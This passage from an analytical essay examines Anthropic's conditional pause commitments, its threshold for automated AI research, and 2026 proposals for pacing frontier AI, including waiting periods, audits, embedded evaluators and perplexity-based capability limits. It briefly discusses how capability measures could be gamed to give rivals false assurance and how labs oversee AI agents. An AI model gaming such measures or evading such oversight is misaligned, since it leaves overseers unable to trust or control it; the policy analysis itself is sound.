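| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed until it no longer has a significant lead |
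| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

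A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if overall AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, with further acceleration likely. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If a model's effective scale (computing power times the efficiency of its algorithms) normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold.

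The row on being in the lead comes closest to the old promise. Under the old rule, a delay lasted until the safeguards were ready. Now it also ends if a rival has nearly caught up. As in Armstrong's model, the lead limits how much time a company can spend on safety, so a company with a six-month lead could delay for six months at most. A follower can end the delay by catching up, even if it is careful itself. The appendix doesn't define "soon" or "significant", and clear evidence about rivals will be scarce as long as labs keep their unreleased models secret.

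The row on competitors' strong measures addresses the assurance game. Anthropic promises not to take advantage of other labs' caution if they are all careful. But the condition covers "all competitors" with highly capable models, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from the promise. Even if each of three rivals independently had a 90 percent chance of having strong measures, the chance that all three did would be only 73 percent.

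Under general upleveling, Anthropic would follow anyone with a better idea. It is the only row under which Anthropic would respond to a single rival's good example, and the only one that could apply without any highly capable model. But it covers only safeguards that Anthropic could adopt about as easily as its rival did, so it would spread precautions that are easy to adopt. If a rival slowed down, this row would not require Anthropic to do the same.

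Neither of the rows that can require a delay covers a close race in which some labs are careless or secretive. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors develop highly capable models at about the same time. One competitor has excellent safeguards, and the other won't reveal what it does. Neither row applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and no strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. People worried about racing fear this situation most, and it is probably also the most likely one.

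In April, version 3.1 of the policy clarified that Anthropic would still be free to pause. The current text adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. That may well be sincere, but a rival can't rely on it as it could on a promise.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

The appendix became less hypothetical on November 10, when Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold for automated research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about that.

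Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about a trend. But together they make it unclear whether Anthropic "has, or is about to have" a highly capable model, as the row on being in the lead requires. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications, and its policy page listed no newer version at the time.

The threshold proved hard to apply in the months before the filing. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, although most of the relevant researchers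 at both organizations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Anthropic had also revised the threshold on July 8. Under the new wording, constant or slowing AI progress doesn't count, even if it is much faster than it would have been without AI's help.

If Anthropic and an evaluator with access to its private data can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, Anthropic will have even more trouble judging a competitor. Anthropic gave up unconditional promises partly because dangerous capabilities are hard to measure, but its conditional promises require it to measure those capabilities in other companies' models too, and to assess the quality of those companies' safeguards.

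### Did Anthropic break a promise?

GovAI describes Anthropic's original promise to pause as a commitment, and employees, customers and regulators could reasonably have relied on it. Critics, including the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, faulted Anthropic for weakening it.

Anthropic's defenders can fairly answer the charge of deceit by saying that the company always called the policy a living document, changed it openly and explained why. That does less to reassure a rival, who now knows that Anthropic may withdraw a promise before keeping it becomes difficult. In the first game above, a rival whose confidence in Anthropic's care fell from 80 percent to 60 percent would switch from being careful to being reckless.

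If a reckless follower gets a payoff of 3 against a careful leader, a credible unconditional promise leads the follower to be careful too, and Anthropic gave up something valuable by dropping its old promise. If the payoff is 5, followers would have exploited the promise, and Anthropic was right to look for another arrangement. Anthropic assumes something close to the second case in its argument, but the race to the top it hopes for requires something closer to the first. It could be right about both if some rivals, or some safeguards, fit one case and some the other.

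The change probably also makes Anthropic's example less persuasive. Other companies couldn't easily call such a commitment impractical while Anthropic stood by it, but now Anthropic has called it impractical itself. There is no good evidence yet that rivals weakened their own policies in response. OpenAI adopted its clause on careless competitors ten months before Anthropic's change, so it can't have been copying Anthropic.

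*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a company can still influence its rivals by example through other channels, such as hiring. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because companies that want to hire the same people have a selfish reason to respond. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or say what the other companies then did, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

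He also admits that a leading company has more influence over others, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the race, because he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety far too low. He also worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters.

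### Four attempts at a common minimum

A rule that applied to every lab would remove much of the need to guess what rivals are doing. In 2026, several groups proposed such a rule or signed something similar.

| Attempt | Main content | Could rivals verify compliance? | Would it bind labs that don't sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development | There is nothing to comply with yet | No |
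| White House accord, September | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Only if they can trust and read the audits | No |
| Amodei's proposals, November | A law with outside testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period | Partly, through evaluators and a government agency | Yes, within the United States |
| OpenAI's proposal, November | Agreed limits on capability, which labs may pass only with adequate safeguards | Only with a reliable measure and access to unreleased models | No |

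More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Conditional promises are so weak because nobody can yet show that a lab has slowed down. The letter addresses that problem, though it commits no company to anything. The signatories also know more than the public does, and many of them presumably stand to gain from their employers' growth, so their warning is somewhat more credible than one from people who would lose nothing if AI development slowed.

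The September accord came from the companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia as the companies at the White House meeting. It also reports that the White House was considering whether to give the voluntary accord legal force.

Outside audits are the most useful part of the accord for the assurance game, provided that competitors learn the results and trust the auditor. But an auditor can check only what a company has promised, and a lab can have excellent internal controls and still develop AI as fast as it can. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race. All six companies are American, so the accord doesn't restrain Chinese labs such as DeepSeek either.

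### A waiting period, and who goes first

Amodei's November essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to control the pace of frontier development. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, and the government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants any federal law to set mainly minimum standards, so that states could go further in most areas. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law.

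The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future models. The wait is meant to stop each generation of AI from immediately speeding up work on the next. A government agency could lengthen it.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for such research. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its safeguards weren't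 good enough by January.

These steps show that Anthropic will accept some delay even if its rivals don't, despite what its policy says about acting alone. Amodei recommends a delay of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic offers 14 days unconditionally, and the other 46 to 76 depend in practice on a law that would make its rivals wait too.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has estimated what the delays would achieve. The figures below are medians of very uncertain forecasts from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

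| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. For the same reason, the delay probably shortens Anthropic's lead by much less than six weeks. Rivals can infer something about the company's intentions from the delay, but not that it is willing to fall far behind.

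In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. If an AI that nobody can stop is six model generations away, he calculates, six waits of 14 days would gain less than three months. His main objection is that the offer depends on what rivals do. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, regardless of others' actions.

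This objection is strong if Anthropic's own models are the main danger. It is weaker if a rival would build an equally dangerous model at almost the same time, because Anthropic's longer wait would then delay the disaster very little. The AI Futures Project takes a position between the two. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American labs should resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. This plan also depends on what competitors do, but it begins with a pause, which gives the rival a chance to respond.

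### What a rival could check

Rivals can't verify a lab's waiting period because they can't see when the lab finished training a model or whether its researchers have started using it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. If embedded evaluators confirmed the figures, such measurements could show whether a lab was really holding back.

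Evidence that reassures a rival may also help it catch up. When METR examined Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed some information from METR's published assessment, including forecasts about future models. Zinner quotes its explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An evaluator can avoid this problem by reading the private data and publishing only its conclusion. The rival then has to trust the evaluator's judgment, and the 1.97 case shows that an evaluator with good access may still not be able to give a clear answer.

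Unlike the voluntary arrangements, a law would apply to American labs whether or not they agreed to it. A cautious lab could wait without wondering whether its American rivals had already started, but the law couldn't bind labs in China. Amodei relies on chip export controls to preserve the American lead, and on talks with China about safety. Lifland doubts that this is enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and the American lead is much shorter.

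### Limits on capability

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Labs could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time.

Labs would need a common measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Evaluators could calculate perplexity for every lab's models on the same text, which makes it easier to compare than the quality of a safety argument.

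Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. A lab could then stay within the limit while its models became more capable, and the figures it showed its rivals would give them false assurance.

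Kaplan's objections are to the measure used, and a better one might meet them. But a capability limit also stops the leader first. If a follower six months behind has signed, it stops at the same limit six months later, so the leader loses its lead but doesn't fall behind. A follower that hasn't signed can keep going and overtake the leader. A leader should therefore be much more reluctant to accept a capability limit than a 14-day wait, unless it is confident that the same limit will bind every serious competitor.
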